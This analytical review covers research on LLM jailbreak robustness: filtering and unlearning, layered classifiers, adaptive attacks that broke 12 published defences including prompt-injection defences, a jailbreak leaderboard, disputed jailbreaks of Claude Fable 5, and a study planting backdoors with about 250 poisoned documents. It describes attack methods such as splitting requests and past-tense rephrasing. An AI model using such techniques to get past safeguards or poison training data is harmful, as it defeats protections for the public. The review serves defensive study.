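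*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion parameters, undoing the combined defense took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, or 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million. The model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so the attacker needed about 0.01% as many as the original training used.

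Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' tests but only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The two groups used different topics and model sizes, and they also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the model predicted medical papers. Their very different estimates of how durable filtering is illustrate the evaluation problem that Rando and colleagues describe.

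The newer work improves on unlearning but doesn't yet solve the problem. An attack that once took a handful of examples may now take a dataset, some skill and perhaps a hundred dollars. That could stop a casual user but probably not a determined group. Filtering is also better suited to dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It is less obvious what to leave out of the training data to prevent cyberattacks, since writing exploits uses the same programming skills that make a model useful.

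### Two objections

One opposing view that Rando and colleagues discuss is that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem. On this view, an image classifier's right answer depends on the input, since it has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures but never for a picture of a cat, while a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context. The researchers reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. This makes it hard to define what a chatbot must never explain, let alone test whether it does.

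The reply seems right for chemistry or hacking, where harmless and harmful questions overlap, but it is weaker for a narrow rule, such as never using a particular slur. Schwinn and colleagues also point out that language helps defenders, because a filter can identify what a request is about, whereas early detectors for adversarial images had to find changes too small to see. Companies rely on this when they put layers of filters around closed models.

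Another objection is that the field only looks stuck because researchers have mostly moved on from toy problems like the image one, where they could make steadier progress, to defending against real attackers. Rando and colleagues answer that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, there is "little hope" for the broader and vaguer ones.

That answer holds only if progress on a toy problem carries over. Schwinn and colleagues, who favour simpler problems themselves, admit that it often hasn't. Image defences that did well against small pixel changes could still fail when someone changed the colours. People also discovered that they could jailbreak most leading language models of the time by putting a harmful request in the past tense, which automated attacks had missed. Anyone who makes the objection also accepts that the problems became harder, since the objection is about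 why they did.

### Simpler problems or better measurements

The other two position papers from early 2025 agree with much of this argument but propose different solutions. Schwinn and colleagues would switch to tasks where it is easier to tell whether an attack worked. For example, a researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which is much easier to check than whether a response is harmful. Or a company could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden phrase. A working attack is then certain to exist, so if a search doesn't find it, the problem is with the search. This would give jailbreak researchers back a check that image researchers had.

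Beyer and colleagues mostly keep the task and try to measure it better. Common test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and with 75 successes out of 150, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. They recommend larger sets, more than one judge, and a person to check about 100 responses whenever someone introduces a new attack or defence. They also want test sets to look more like real conversations, in more languages, while Schwinn and colleagues want them simpler. Schwinn and three others are among the authors on both papers, so they presumably see the two as compatible. A hidden key is a good way to compare search methods, but the realistic tests are necessary to judge how safe a product is.

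Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, against their own argument, that flawed measurements may not be such an obstacle, since image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard metrics were biased and often disagreed with human taste. The comparison is less reassuring for security, because people can see when a generated picture is bad but can't tell a weak defence from a strong one until somebody breaks it.

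That makes independent testing important, but Schwinn and colleagues expected little of it to happen because attacks on language models take so much computing power and effort. They were probably too pessimistic. Hossain and colleagues have since tested other people's defences on a large scale, and Fang and colleagues have done the same for published jailbreaks.

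## Whether robustness is achievable, and what changed with the move to Anthropic

Rando accepts that commercial systems have become harder to break. In the ICLR Blogposts version of the jailbreak essay, Rando attributes most of that progress to closed, multi-component systems that outsiders can't inspect. Rando writes that worst-case robustness "remains unsolved" and that people have broken every system "in some way or another". Rando is describing early 2025 and doesn't claim that a solution is impossible.

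### Layers and secrecy

A closed product can put several safeguards around a model, such as a filter on the user's request, another on the answer and a monitor for suspicious accounts. If three filters each miss one harmful request in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same request once in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all have the same blind spot, three filters are no better than one. Attackers look for shared blind spots, so the true rate is probably between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Secrecy also helps, because an attacker who doesn't know which filter blocked a request has to guess what to change.

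In *Position*, the latest version of the joint position paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend their complaint about silent updates to this whole approach. The approach protects users, but nobody outside the company can design an attack for a defence they can't see. They write that the apparent gains in safety "may come at the cost of genuine security understanding".

They support this with cases in which a lack of outside scrutiny had bad results. One is the copy-protection software that Sony BMG hid on music CDs, which left customers' computers open to attack. Another is the smartphone app for the 2020 Iowa caucuses. The app failed because of a coding fault, not an attack, so it supports outside review in general better than it supports their point about security breaches.

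### Published defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which Tramèr co-authored without Rando, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and plenty of computing power. The team's methods included automated searches that improve an attack step by step and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They attacked each defence with whichever of these seemed most likely to work.

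The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences for prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads), a fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 12 included Circuit Breakers, which Rando had suggested as a target, and none proved robust.

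This strongly supports Rando's view of worst-case robustness, but it is weak evidence about products that layer several defences. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken in isolation, and deliberately ignored how much effort it took. A company that bans suspicious accounts may never give an attacker enough attempts to run such a search.

### How hard deployed systems are to break

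In *State of Jailbreaks*, an AI Security Institute talk from December 2025, Xander Davies measured how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. The team broke one model in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, but the team had still broken every model it had tried.

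Davies acknowledges that hours of work are a rough measure, because they depend on who is attacking and what they already know. They still show where companies have put their effort. Attackers needed around five hours to get one model to comply with requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. In a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. Davies attributes robustness to deliberate investment in separate classifiers and extra training. That mostly agrees with Rando's explanation, although better training improves the model itself and not just the system around it.

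FAR.AI compared four companies' models under the same conditions in the week of July 13, 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

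| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. An attacker using the same toolkit would probably have to spend at least that much to produce a universal jailbreak for those models, if the toolkit can produce one at all.

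The results for Claude and GPT are impressive, but they don't establish worst-case robustness. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of them worked, there would be more than 300,000 working attacks, yet even a uniform random sample of 1,000 combinations would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of missing them all.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are usually the strongest. Zhu and colleagues had already used an automated search of that general kind to get past Anthropic's filters on earlier Claude models. FAR.AI therefore describes its test as a minimum standard. Models that fail it are easy to break, but a better attack may still succeed against those that pass.

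The test is evidence against a bleak reading of Rando's position. Two companies used publicly described methods to stop attacks that two of their competitors could not, so part of the remaining problem is that some developers haven't applied those methods. Progress within a company can also be uneven. xAI eliminated the ten universal biological jailbreaks found with expert guidance in Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

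FAR.AI also ranked closed products from the outside, which suggests that secrecy prevents less evaluation than the position paper implies. But an outsider can't tell which layer stopped an attack, or whether that layer would stop a different attack. The ranking may be enough for a buyer or a regulator, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know why a defence works.

### The disputed jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5

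In June 2026 at least three groups reported jailbreaks of Fable 5, and they meant quite different things by the word.

Shortly after Fable 5's release on June 9, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its restrictions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the bypass as real. Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals without defeating the separate classifiers, that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only public information.

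The report behind the US government's June order came from researchers at Amazon. Fable 5 had found minor flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and described the behaviour as a borderline case. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and the Amazon technique had got the model to answer requests of this kind. The technique was therefore a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since it produced something the safeguards were meant to block, but apparently not a dangerous one.

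Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The security company 0DIN reported that 130 of the jailbreaks it already knew about still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall is good evidence that Anthropic had become better at stopping known attacks, but a fixed list of jailbreaks can't show how a model would do against an attack designed for it.

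None of these reports described a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one without success, but it expected someone to find one eventually. By June 30 it called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. This is the company's view and not necessarily Rando's, and it is more pessimistic than his statement that the problem is unsolved.

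### Rating jailbreaks by severity

If jailbreaks will keep turning up, a company needs a way to decide which ones are urgent. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which followed Fable 5's return in July, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. The scores add up to a provisional level, which evaluators can raise but not lower.

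A scale like this would have been useful in June, when people used the same word for both a working attack on a classifier and some general information about chemistry. It also gives researchers a better target than attack success rate, which doesn't measure whether an attack adds any new capability.

It doesn't measure robustness, though. A low rating means that a particular jailbreak does little harm, and the next one may do more. The position paper's objection also applies to the way it treats secrecy. A technique gets the lowest score for availability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but the weakness exists even before it is published, and another attacker may find it independently.

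### Adam Gleave's case for optimism

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard report, worked on adversarial robustness for most of a decade believing the problem was unsolvable. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said defenders now have the advantage "with the right technologies", at least when the attacker wants detailed help over many exchanges.

The argument depends on a difference between chatbots and image classifiers. An attacker can fool a classifier with meaningless changes to an image. To help build a weapon, however, a chatbot must understand what the attacker wants and give coherent answers for thousands of words, while a separate monitor can check the conversation throughout. Many models also reason in writing before they answer, and Gleave finds it hard to stop a jailbroken model from mentioning its harmful purpose there. If limited to one defence,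 Gleave would choose a monitor that reads this reasoning.

Rando and colleagues give a reason for caution about a related defence, which looks for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's internal activations. Researchers once detected adversarial images in a similar way, and newer attacks defeated those detectors. The comparison is weaker for a monitor that reads plain text, because the harmful content has to appear somewhere for the attacker to use it. But an attacker can still ask for it in disguised form or in innocent-looking pieces.

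Gleave's optimism doesn't extend to open-weight models, which FAR.AI has always broken within a few hours. He is also less optimistic about safeguards against cyberattacks, because the code for an attack can look much like ordinary software. A company can block almost everything related to biology and annoy relatively few customers. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, for example, he was switched to a weaker model. But a company can't block programming that broadly, because much of its revenue comes from it.

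Gleave and Rando therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Gleave still thinks a determined expert could break the best-defended systems in weeks. They disagree about whether that counts as a successful defense. Requiring weeks of expert work instead of ten minutes would put a universal jailbreak out of reach for most criminals, which is a large practical gain. But a government could easily do that work, and a group that bought or stole the finished jailbreak wouldn't have to. Rando judges defenses by whether a successful attack exists, and by that standard the problem remains unsolved.

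### From ETH Zurich to Anthropic

Rando worked with AI companies well before joining one full-time. Rando's *CV* lists a doctorate at ETH Zurich from 2023 and contract work for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network from January 2024. Rando then interned on Meta's generative AI safety team in the summer of 2024. The 2025 workshop version of the position paper lists Rando's affiliation as ETH Zurich, and the October 2025 poisoning study lists both ETH Zurich and Anthropic.

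Two versions of Rando's homepage show a change in research interests. The earlier one, whose latest news item is from August 2023, lists scalable red-teaming, how language models affect human behaviour, detecting dangerous new capabilities, overseeing superintelligent systems in narrow fields, and how language models fail. A later version, copied on an unrelated site, describes Rando as a safety researcher at Anthropic who is finishing a doctorate, and lists data poisoning, red-teaming at scale, the offensive capabilities of language models and the security of agents.

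The later list is closer to conventional computer security and no longer includes human behaviour or superintelligence. The move to Anthropic doesn't explain the whole shift. Red-teaming is on both lists, and Rando worked on data poisoning (planting material in training data to change how a model behaves) in one of Rando's master's projects and at Meta. The focus on agents fits the essay's advice to study new threat models as products change.

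### The poisoning study

Much of the earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more text. If the data grows 40-fold, the attacker needs 40 times as many documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models of every size they tried. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The largest dataset was more than 40 times the smallest, so the share of poisoned text that an attacker needed fell steeply as the models grew. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

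The result removes one reason to expect larger models to be safer from poisoning. But it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model help with a cyberattack, especially after later safety training. In the main experiments the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models.

The study is also a good example of the research that the position paper recommends, because its question is narrow and a computer can check whether the backdoor works. Rando and colleagues had complained that rigorous poisoning experiments require training models from scratch, which costs millions of dollars for a leading model. Souly and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest such experiments to date. Industry and government resources helped, though the experiments were still below frontier scale.

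### A stronger title for the same argument

The position paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* in 2025 and *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* when it appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The four authors are the same, but Rando and Carlini now list Anthropic as their affiliation. Carlini was previously at Google DeepMind.

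The new title makes a stronger claim than the text. Rando and colleagues still write, as they did in 2025, that the field may be making progress on average-case robustness and has "barely improved" worst-case robustness. In the abstract, they now warn that another decade of work "may be failing" to produce meaningful progress, where they previously wrote "may fail". They cite no evidence from after early 2025, so the stronger title isn't based on the failed defences of October 2025 and doesn't account for the improvements that Davies measured.

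Rando's research focus has therefore changed more than the published position on robustness. After moving to a company that sells layered, closed systems, Rando co-authored a paper repeating the same criticism of such systems, including the warning that their complexity and secrecy make them hard to evaluate. A paper with four authors can't show exactly what one of them thinks, and the text may have been reused partly because the four revised it only lightly.
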